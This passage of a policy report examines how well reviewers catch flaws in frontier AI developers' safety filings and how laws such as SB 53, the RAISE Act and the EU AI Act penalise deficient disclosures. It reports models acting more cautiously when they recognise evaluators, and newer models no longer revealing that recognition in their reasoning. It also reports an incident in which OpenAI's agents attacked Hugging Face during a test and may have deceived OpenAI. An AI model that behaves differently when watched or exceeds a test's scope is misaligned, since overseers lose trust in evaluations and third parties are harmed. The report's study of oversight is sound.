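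When flaws are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. In the earlier example of a transparency report with 200 claims, four of them false, a sample of 30 claims contains 0.6 false ones on average. The less skilled reviewer would flag 0.3 of these and 2.9 true claims, so only about 9 per cent of flags would be right. An authority that asked the developer to explain every flag would mostly hear good explanations, and might stop paying close attention before a bad one came up.

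Errors also distort the authority's picture of the industry. If p is the true share of deficient filings, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate, the reviewer will flag this share of filings:

share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

With p at 10 per cent, the less skilled reviewer flags 14 per cent of filings. If no filing were deficient, the same reviewer would still flag 10 per cent, and if 20 per cent were deficient, 18 per cent. The share flagged therefore hardly changes when the industry gets much better or worse. An authority could solve the equation for the true share:

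p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

But to use this correction, it would have to know how often its own reviewers err.

### Why reviewers make mistakes

There is no agreed way to test a frontier model. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), an article in *Scientific American*, no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. Public comments on the draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cited in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 53* (2025), complained that evaluation standards and the science of measurement behind them were also lacking. Two careful reviewers can therefore test the same model and disagree. One might give the model tools and many attempts, find that it crosses the company's threshold and flag the filing, while the other asks each question once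 and passes the filing. Without a standard, the authority can't easily tell which reviewer made the mistake.

Reviewers also depend on the company to explain what they are looking at. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, said that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But those people work for the company. When the fictional developer in the previous section said its three missing test runs had used a faulty file, the reviewer knew to ask for the file's history. Someone who had never run such a test might have believed the explanation even if it was false, or dismissed it even if it was true.

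Expertise in one area does not carry over to another. A filing may cover virology, network security, the statistics of testing and corporate decision-making, and few people can judge all of these. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because a role without one cannot be audited. A reviewer's average sensitivity can hide such gaps. If flaws are equally common in record-keeping, biology and cybersecurity, a generalist who recognises 90 per cent of the first kind but only 30 per cent of the other two has an average sensitivity of 50 per cent. This reviewer misses most of the flaws in biology and cybersecurity, where mistakes could do the most harm.

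A review method that used to work can also fail when models change. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that frontier models behave differently on the same tasks depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models answered more cautiously and their reasoning was longer and more critical. A reviewer who tests such a model from a recognisable account may therefore get safer answers than the public does. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, so a reviewer could spot the problem. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer show this recognition in their reasoning and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

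Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is watching, for example in ordinary use. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use do not let reviewers anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. Samples from real use can show whether the test results were typical, but they will rarely include anyone trying to build a weapon, so they can't replace tests designed to find dangerous abilities.

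Finally, several reviewers can make the same mistake. The California expert group argued that outside evaluation draws on thousands of people who are willing to look for risks and whose different backgrounds help reveal blind spots. This is a good argument for letting many people test a public model, but it applies less well to confidential reviews, which only a few organisations have the skills and access to carry out. These organisations also share ideas. Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which test AI models, co-wrote the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues. Collaboration like this can raise standards, but if every evaluator learns the same method of drawing out a model's abilities, a model whose abilities are underestimated by that method will pass every review.

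### What second looks have found

It is unclear whether anyone has measured how often reviewers of frontier AI filings catch real problems or raise false alarms. California has required companies to file only since January 2026, so researchers would have had few mandatory filings to study. METR's published reviews of Anthropic list the issues METR's staff found, but someone else would have to review the same reports, with at least the same access, to learn what they missed.

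Another AI law, in New York City, provides a rare direct comparison of two reviews of the same companies. Under Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion must commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

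The comparison does not show exactly what share of real violations the department found, because the comptroller's 17 were unproven potential violations and one company may have had several. Still, if only eight of the 17 were real and the department's one was among them, the department would have found one in eight. The comptroller's staff could also have missed some violations, which would make the department's share lower.

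Lack of knowledge was only part of the cause. According to DLA Piper, the department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for these checks but did not use it, and did not consult the city's technology office about potential violations. Complaints would not have caught the missed problems either, because three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. A published bias audit is also much easier to judge than a frontier AI filing, since the required figures are selection and scoring rates for different groups and the ratios between them. If officials could miss most of the potential problems in these audits, a general enforcement office asked to assess tests for biological weapons might do no better.

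Financial auditing offers far more data. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that Congress created after the Enron scandal, inspects audits of listed American companies. It counts an audit as seriously deficient if the audit firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026) reported that the latest results for the six largest firms, published on 13 August 2026, were much better than in previous years.

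| Share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| These "Big Four" firms combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Smaller firms tend to do worse than the Big Four. In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found problems in 39 per cent of all the audits it examined and in about half of those by eight mid-sized firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). The board reports separately on audits of brokerage firms, and found faults in 66 per cent of those it inspected in 2025, down from more than 75 per cent a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The 2025 sample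 covered 103 brokerage audits by 61 firms, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026).

These rates, often described as error rates, are a poor measure of how often auditors reach a wrong conclusion, because an auditor with too little evidence may still give the right opinion. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) lists three deficient audits out of 64, and the inspection did not lead to corrected accounts or a changed opinion in any of the three. The board often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong, because it sees the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but not the company's own books.

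The rates also do not describe a typical audit. The board chose 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits because they seemed risky, four because they involved topics of special interest, and only 12 at random. It examined only parts of each audit, mostly the difficult ones. All three deficient audits came from the risk-based group. Finding none among the 12 random picks rules out only a deficiency rate above roughly 22 per cent across all Deloitte's audits, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable between firms or years.

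The recent fall in the rates has also raised doubts about the inspectors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates a one-in-14,000 probability that chance alone explains the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025. Had the earlier trend continued, the rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent rather than 8. Over the same period, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The author suspects that the board or the commission removed findings after firms objected, but calls any explanation speculative because the process is confidential by law.

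The firms attribute the lower rate to better audits. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from investing $1 billion in technology and staff. The rate could also fall if the board changed how it picked audits to inspect, although Deloitte's split between risk-based and random picks was almost identical in 2024 and 2025. Outside the United States, the trend seems less favourable. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports a survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions, which found that the three-year average rate of inspection findings at the six largest networks had risen from 30 to 33 per cent.

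Financial auditors have detailed standards and professional examinations, and a specialised regulator has inspected them for two decades. Yet inspectors still find that many auditors signed opinions without enough evidence. Frontier AI reviewers will start with none of these advantages, so an authority would be unwise to assume that they rarely err. It is also hard to know whether reviewers are improving when the same body measures their errors and can choose to overlook them, as with the American figures.

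### The shortage of qualified reviewers

As the bill stood in July 2025, SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, once more auditors were available. Auditors would have checked both the developer's compliance and whether its safety protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about its practices. The second check would have been valuable because a reviewer can't tell whether a developer has kept a commitment that is too vague. The developer would have sent a summary to the attorney general within 30 days, and auditors who broke the rules would have faced civil penalties.

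The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which added the audits, knew about the shortage. It cited comments describing an immature evaluation industry whose members had trouble getting access to the models. But the committee opposed waiting for the industry to mature. It reasoned, in effect, that few firms would train AI auditors until someone had to hire them, so the government should create the demand first.

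The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a later analysis of the bill, lists the removal of the audit among the amendments of 5 September 2025 but gives no reason for it. San Francisco Public Press counted the loss of auditing among several late changes that weakened the law. The removal also took away the prospect of guaranteed work that might have drawn people into the field. Illinois has since restored some of that demand, but its audits are due to start in 2028, two years earlier than California's would have, so firms have less time to prepare.

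Public agencies do not have large sums to spend on reviewers either. The Assembly's appropriations committee estimated that the Office of Emergency Services might need low millions of dollars a year for its duties under SB 53. Ten reviews could cost more than that, even at the lowest assurance level, AAL-1. The California Legislature reported an estimate that hiring enforcement staff would cost the state's justice department at least low hundreds of thousands of dollars. That might pay for one or two specialists, but not for a team covering biology, cybersecurity and loss of control.

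In the European Union, a shortage of evaluators can excuse a company from outside evaluation. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must let independent external evaluators test their models. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it can show that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

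The second exception is understandable, since a company cannot hire experts who do not exist. But a company that wants to avoid scrutiny has little reason to search hard, and the exception is most likely to apply to new dangers that few people know how to test for. The American FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, has a similar weakness, because very large developers would not have to retain a licensed verifier until one was available. An authority could limit the problem by keeping its own list of qualified evaluators and when they are available, and allowing the exception only if nobody on the list could do the work.

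### Competence rules and mixed teams

Lawmakers can require reviewers to be competent, as Illinois does and the FRONTIER Act would, but such a rule needs a way to tell who is competent. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialty endorsements, so that an organisation could qualify to review cybersecurity but not biology. This suits the work better than a single licence, which would hide gaps in a reviewer's expertise just as an average sensitivity does. However, accreditation based on degrees and years of experience is a weak guide to how many flaws someone will find. For example, the firms whose audits the PCAOB found deficient all employ qualified accountants.

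An authority could measure performance directly by testing candidates on filings with planted flaws. A candidate might receive ten false claims mixed with 50 true ones, along with the supporting records, and pass by flagging at least eight of the false claims and no more than two of the true ones. Someone with a sensitivity of 0.9 would find enough of the false claims 93 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for someone with a sensitivity of 0.5. Someone with a false alarm rate of 0.02 would stay within the limit on true claims 92 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for someone with a rate of 0.1. A fairly short test can therefore separate good reviewers from poor ones. It would also give the authority estimates of s and f, which it could use to correct its figures for the whole industry.

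The test can cover only flaws that its designers know how to plant, so it would not reveal a blind spot that the whole field shares. The authority would also need to replace the filings often, because candidates would tell others about them and the methods would change. If it set the pass mark too high, there might be nobody left to hire, and companies in Europe could then claim the exception.

Since few organisations have every kind of expertise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that reviewers hire subcontractors or form consortia. The following table shows how much adding specialists could help the generalist with an average sensitivity of 0.5. Each specialist raises the team's sensitivity in one area from 0.3 to 0.9, and flaws are equally common in all three areas.

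| Team | Sensitivity in record-keeping, biology and cybersecurity | Average | Chance of finding at least one of four deficient filings in ten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist alone | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5 | 42% |
| With a biologist | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.7 | 55% |
| With a biologist and a security specialist | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 65% |

Ten reviews by the full team achieve about as much as 18 or 19 by the generalist alone. Whether using the team is cheaper depends on the specialists' fees, but the team also finds flaws that the generalist would probably miss however many filings they read.

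The calculation assumes that each flaw falls within one specialist's field, but some flaws are visible only when findings from different fields are compared. A biologist may judge that a test was well designed, and a security specialist may judge that the company protected its model, without either noticing that the company had changed the model between the two checks. The team needs a leader who knows enough about each area to see when the findings do not fit together. Financial regulators are also wary of divided work. In 2025 the PCAOB's team for current risks and emerging topics focused partly on audits in which a firm had sent procedures to offshore service centres or was not the lead auditor.

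### Standard forms and second reviews

A standard format for reviewers' reports would take little effort and would help an authority compare them. Brundage and colleagues want each report to cover the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. If a form has a space for the model version tested, the reviewer has to look it up or leave a visible gap. Standard forms should reduce careless omissions and make it obvious when two reviewers have used different methods.

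An inexperienced reviewer can't learn from a form whether a test was too easy. A form may even encourage reviewers to fill in every box and stop thinking, the "checkbox exercise" that Brundage and colleagues fear. More basically, a form helps only if officials use it, as New York's workbook shows. The authority could refuse to accept a review without a completed form.

Second reviews are expensive, and their value depends on the authority's goal. If two reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 0.1 independently check the same ten filings, and the authority acts when either raises a flag, their joint sensitivity is 0.75. The chance of finding at least one of the four deficient filings among the 40 rises from 42 to 58 per cent. Using the same 20 reviews on 20 different filings would raise it to 69 per cent. Acting on either reviewer's flag also nearly doubles the false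 alarm rate, to 0.19.

Using the second reviewer to confirm flags works better against false alarms. If a specialist with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.02 checks only what the first reviewer flagged, about 96 per cent of the confirmed flags in the sample of ten will be right, compared with 36 per cent of the first reviewer's flags. The specialist would check only 1.4 filings on average. An authority should probably get this confirmation before it makes any accusation.

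But confirming flags does not catch the deficient filings that the first reviewer passed. Joint sensitivity even falls slightly, to 0.45, because the specialist will sometimes dismiss a correct flag. To find missed deficiencies, someone has to re-examine filings that have passed, as the New York comptroller did. An authority could re-examine a few each year, chosen at random. Only about 6 per cent of the filings passed by the less skilled reviewer would be deficient, so the authority would learn slowly how often deficiencies are missed. It might also need to plant flaws in filings to get a reliable estimate.

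All these figures are correct only if the reviewers err independently. If both use the same test and it can't detect the flaw, the second review will miss it too. The authority should therefore choose a second reviewer who has different training, uses different methods and, where possible, works for a different employer. Because the field is so small, the authority may have to look to universities, other industries or foreign institutes.

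Brundage and colleagues would make second reviews permanent by creating an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit body would need government approval for its standards and could revoke a reviewer's accreditation. The dispute over the PCAOB's latest results suggests that the new body should also publish how many findings it drops and why, without confidential details. Audit firms have 30 days to challenge a draft PCAOB inspection report, and the public never learns which findings the board drops as a result. A dropped finding could be a false alarm that the firm corrected or a real deficiency that the firm persuaded the board to drop, and published reasons would help outsiders tell which.

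### Reviewing with AI

AI tools can read much more than a human team can, so they could reduce the need for sampling. Suppose an AI system compares all 200 claims in the transparency report with the developer's records, and flags 90 per cent of false claims and 10 per cent of true ones. On average, it would flag 3.6 of the four false claims and about 20 of the 196 true ones. Only 15 per cent of its flags would be right, so they would be useless as a basis for accusations but very good for choosing what a person should read. The human reviewer would check about 23 claims and would almost certainly find a false one. Checking 30 claims chosen at random would give the same reviewer a 48 per cent chance of finding one.

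AI is therefore most useful where a person can easily check its answers. Anthropic's Claude calculated the probabilities for the audit results in the CLS Blue Sky Blog post, and the author checked the work and offered to send it to readers. Checking is harder when the AI has to interpret long records, as the investigators of the Hugging Face incident found with their analysis agents.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise information too sensitive to show the reviewer directly, and that automated monitoring could alert reviewers when a model's behaviour or settings have changed since the last review. The reviewer couldn't compare a summary with the original, so any error or deliberate omission would go unnoticed unless someone with clearance checked a sample.

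The gain from screening also disappears if the AI system's mistakes are correlated. All four false claims might concern the same flawed biology test, and a system that misses the flaw in one will probably miss it in the others. The human reviewer would then spend the day on 20 harmless claims. The reviewer should spend some of that time on unflagged claims chosen at random, and a specialist should read the ones about biology.

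## What counts as inadequate disclosure, and how it is penalised

A reviewer can report a deficient filing but cannot punish the developer. In California, New York and Illinois, the attorney general has to sue the developer for a civil penalty. In the European Union, the European Commission can impose a fine itself, and the developer can then challenge it in court. In both systems, the authority has to show that the developer committed a specific offence, and some of the worst faults a reviewer could find are not offences.

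### The offences

The penalty clause in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers four offences: failing to publish or send a compliant document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement, and failing to comply with one's own safety framework. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act covers the same four. Neither act makes it a general offence to withhold information that the authority requests, but Article 101 of the EU's AI Act does if the company acts intentionally or negligently.

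| Offence | What California or New York must prove | Does good faith excuse it? | Position under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compliant document | The document was due, and was missing or lacked something the law requires | No | Fine for breaching a duty in the Act |
| Unreported incident | The event met the legal definition, the developer knew enough to start the clock, and the deadline passed | No | Fine for breaching a duty in the Act |
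| False or misleading statement | The statement was false or misleading, on a subject the law covers, and the error was material | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | Fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request |
| Breach of own framework | The framework required something that the developer did not do | No | No separate offence, but possible evidence that the company failed to manage its risks |
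| Withholding information from the authority | No general offence | – | Fine for refusing documents, information or access to a model |

The easiest violation to prove is a missing or incomplete document. Because the law requires a compliant document, publishing an incomplete report is the same violation as publishing nothing. The fictional developer in the earlier example wrote that it had assessed the risk of losing control of its model, but left out the result. An attorney general could prove the omission by comparing the report with the statute. If the developer had also relaxed its danger threshold in March without publishing the change within 30 days, that would be a second violation. The state would not have to show that anyone meant to hide anything.

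Whether failing to report an incident is an offence depends largely on what the developer knew. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline can start with a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer can't delay it by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion. Neither deadline starts merely because a better-run company would have noticed the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may avoid this offence. It may still have broken its framework, which has to explain how it identifies incidents.

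A frontier developer may not make any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The ban covers more than filings, so a misleading blog post could also break the law. Large developers must also tell the truth about whether they follow their frameworks.

The fictional developer's claim about biology questions shows how hard this offence can be to prove. The company left out three test runs that scored above its danger threshold, but the published average of the other five was correct, so the state would have to argue that this average was misleading. The company could reply that the omission was immaterial because the average of all eight runs is still below the threshold. The state could answer that readers would want to know that three of the eight runs had exceeded it.

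Even if the state won that argument, the company could use the good-faith defence if it had made the statement honestly and reasonably. An engineer who left out the three runs after confirming they had used a faulty file would probably meet both conditions. One who assumed the file was faulty because the scores looked too high might be honest but unreasonable. A reviewer's interviews and the dates on the company's files would therefore matter as much as the scores.

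The defence does not apply to breaches of the framework. If a company reasonably misreads its own framework, skips a test and then reports that it complied, it has a defence for the report but not for the skipped test. This makes the framework offence potentially the most powerful of the four, but only against companies that made clear promises.

SB 53 requires all frontier developers to publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements, but its penalty clause applies only to large ones. New York's penalty clause has the same limit. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue could apparently break these rules without owing a penalty under either act. California might still be able to sue it under the state's general law against unlawful business practices.

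### How large the fines can be

The following table gives the maximum penalty under each law, bill and past proposal. Courts and agencies can impose less, and most of these texts require them to consider how serious the violation was.

| Law or bill | Status | Maximum | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Law | $1 million per violation | Court, in a suit by the attorney general |
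| New York, RAISE Act | Law, from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Court, in a suit by the attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law, from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Court, in a suit by the attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | $1 million per violation per day | Court, in a suit by the US attorney general or a participating state's |
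| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Law, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Law, with a grace period for fines | 30 million won, about $20,000 | Government |
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, then 30% | Court, in a suit by the attorney general |

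The maximum European fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3 per cent of turnover for larger companies. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. In California, the same company could be fined at most $1 million for a single violation.

The total penalties in the American laws depend on what counts as one violation, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not define. If a transparency report contains ten false statements and a court treats the report as one violation, the maximum is $1 million in either state. If the court counts each statement separately, the maximum is $10 million in California. In New York it could be $28 million, because the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the RAISE Act leaves unclear whether the $3 million maximum applies to every violation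 after the first, or only once a court has penalised the company for an earlier one.

Under the FRONTIER Act, penalties could accumulate daily. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the limit of $1 million per violation per day would apply both to the bill's reporting and audit duties and to very large developers' duties towards their independent verification organisations (IVOs). A developer that refused for 90 days to give records to its IVO could owe up to $90 million. It is less clear how daily penalties would apply to a false statement, because a court would have to decide whether the violation ended when the company published the statement or continued until the company corrected it.

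An earlier version of California's SB 53 set a much higher maximum penalty of $10 million. The amendments that reduced it also added the good-faith defence, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have based the maximum fine on the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices. In the bill's final form, the maximum was 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. If the computing power cost $100 million, the fines could reach $10 million and $30 million. They applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer would not have owed them for an incomplete report alone.

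Early drafts of SB 1047 would also have exposed executives to personal penalties. The California Legislature's *SB1047* (2024), a version from April 2024, would have required a developer's chief technology officer or a more senior executive to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The legislature removed the perjury penalty before passing the bill. None of the four offences in SB 53 carries a personal penalty for the executive who approves a false filing.

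### Taking a developer to court

In the American states, the officials who receive most filings are not the ones who can sue over them. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports to appropriate state agencies, but that clause does not mention the summaries of risks from internal use, which the office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. It is unclear whether staff who noticed that a summary was false could show it to the attorney general. New York avoids this problem by expressly allowing its office to share both kinds of document and telling it to consider sending them to the attorney general.

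Employees can also report directly to the attorney general. SB 53 protects staff who report violations of the act if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can sue if the company retaliates. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

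An attorney general who suspects a violation can investigate, usually by issuing subpoenas for documents and testimony, and then file a civil complaint. The state must ordinarily prove that the violation more likely than not occurred, a lower standard than in a criminal trial. If it succeeds, the court sets the penalty. Either side can appeal, and an appeals court will generally decide questions of law afresh but defer to the trial court on the facts.

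A reviewer's report can start this process but would probably not win the case on its own. Courts generally treat such a report as hearsay, because the reviewer wrote it outside court, where the other side could not question the reviewer. The state would need to call the reviewer as a witness and put the underlying records in evidence. For the missing loss-of-control result, a judge could compare the developer's report with the statute and would hardly need a reviewer. For the three missing test runs, the state would need the complete logs, proof that they were authentic, and an expert to explain why the runs mattered.

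The developer's lawyers would also question the reviewer's competence. American federal courts can consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, and nobody appears to have measured the error rate of frontier AI filing reviews. A reviewer would be harder to discredit if they had found flaws planted to check their skill, or if a second specialist had confirmed their findings. The developer could still bring its own expert, and a court would find it easier to decide whether a test took place than whether it was hard enough.

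Findings from an adequacy review would be useful mainly as background. Even if the court accepted a reviewer's finding that a company's safeguards were weak, that would not prove any of the four offences. But if the company had publicly described the same safeguards as strong, the finding could help show that its description was misleading.

Under the FRONTIER Act, reviewers' findings could lead to faster action in an emergency. An IVO that found a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. After making a preliminary determination, the Secretary could restrict or suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and could last up to 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding.

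The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Violating the order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. An IVO's report might therefore be enough to stop a model for several weeks before any court examined the evidence.

### Fines without a lawsuit

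The European Commission investigates, decides and sets the fine itself. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask a developer for documents or information. The request must give the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can have the model evaluated. It can also ask the developer to change its practices or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

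Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The Commission must also consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A reviewer's report is used more directly here than in an American suit. The Commission can rely on its experts' findings as part of its own case file without first persuading a judge to admit them. The company can respond to the findings before the decision and dispute them again in court, so the Commission may still lose the case if they contain mistakes.

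The European authority can impose a fine without having to win a trial first, whereas in California a judge hears both sides before anyone owes anything. The main safeguard against a hasty or unfair fine in Europe is therefore the appeal. However, the same institution investigates and decides the case, and officials who have spent a year building a case may find it hard to abandon it.

The Commission has already penalised poor disclosure under another law. On 5 December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It found that X's blue checkmark misled users, because anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were. It also found that X's public ad database lacked required information, including who had paid for each ad, and that X obstructed researchers' access to public data. X challenged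 the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

The Commission opened that case in December 2023, issued preliminary findings in July 2024, and took almost two years in total to reach a decision. At the same speed, an AI case begun on 2 August 2026 would finish in the summer of 2028. Officials could see much of the evidence against X on the website, but they would need a developer's internal records to prove that it left bad test results out of a safety report.

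New York will have a small administrative fine in addition to its attorney general's suits. A large developer must file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. If it fails to file the statement or correct false information in it, the office that administers the RAISE Act can fine it $1,000 a day after giving notice and holding a hearing. Only a court can penalise a false transparency report.

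South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also relies on administrative fines. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. If a developer fails to do so, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem, and can fine it up to 30 million won only if it disobeys. The same maximum applies to companies that fail to tell users they are dealing with AI, and to foreign companies that fail to appoint a required local representative.

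The Korean government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines, so the earliest would come in January 2027. A company that objects to an administrative fine within 60 days can have a court decide it. South Korea lets developers fix a bad filing before they owe anything. This suits honest mistakes, but a company that deliberately files a false report gets the same chance, so it can wait to correct the report until someone notices.

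### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 about five weeks after the act took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level against *misalignment*, meaning a model deceiving people or pursuing aims of its own, and that OpenAI had broken the framework by releasing the model without those safeguards.

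OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability, although the company had no definitive test for it and relied on indirect ones. A spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

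The two sides disagreed mainly about what the framework required, and only a court could settle that. A reviewer could establish which safeguards OpenAI had in place on the release date, how it had tested for autonomy, and how staff had interpreted the framework before anyone complained. Emails from 2025 that described the safeguards as mandatory at the High level would weaken OpenAI's case, while earlier decisions that followed the narrower interpretation would strengthen it.

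The good-faith defence might not help OpenAI if the court agreed with the Midas Project. It would protect OpenAI's public statements if the company honestly and reasonably believed it had complied, but SB 53 has no such defence for breaking the framework itself. A court might still be reluctant to penalise a company for choosing one of two plausible interpretations of its own document.

If courts accept that argument, developers have a reason to write vaguely. New York's requirement that frameworks describe the company's practices "in detail" could help. The FRONTIER Act would go further by having the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. Regulators could also treat a new interpretation as a change to the framework, which the company would have to publish and justify within SB 53's deadline. The company would then struggle to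 excuse a missed safeguard by reinterpreting the old wording afterwards.

California does not appear to have sued OpenAI over the complaint. The attorney general has no duty to respond publicly to allegations from outside groups, so the apparent lack of a lawsuit does not show that the state found the complaint baseless.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53

State officials said the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The attack still looks like the kind of event that incident reporting is for.

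Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack appears to have caused none of these.

The fourth kind, a model's deception of its own developer, doesn't require physical harm, so the state could argue that it applies here. The exception for tests designed to produce such deception might not apply, because OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, as well as attacking Hugging Face, and that the deception increased the risk of a catastrophe.

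This definition is narrow partly because legislators made a late change, limiting some categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to the committee's list of amendments. A company can therefore lose control of a model and owe the state no report as long as nobody gets hurt, so officials get less warning than they might. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that Newsom had made a mistake in choosing the narrower law.

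New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws probably wouldn't have covered the attack either. The FRONTIER Act might have, because the summary from Trahan's office lists loss of control as a critical safety incident without requiring death or injury.

An event can fall outside the reporting duty and still involve a violation of SB 53. A framework has to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI could have committed the framework offence if it had promised particular controls in its framework and did not apply them, and the false-statement offence if it made misleading claims about those controls. To find out, an investigator would have to compare the framework's wording with what OpenAI's staff did in the weeks before the attack.

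### California's suit against OpenAI

State officials began preparing for possible legal action within weeks of the attack. On 4 August 2026, a group of state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI in a letter that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, and asked it to preserve all relevant documents. California opened a formal investigation that month. It served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

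On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two legal grounds, neither of them SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is a Civil Code provision that lets public officials act against a *public nuisance*, a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

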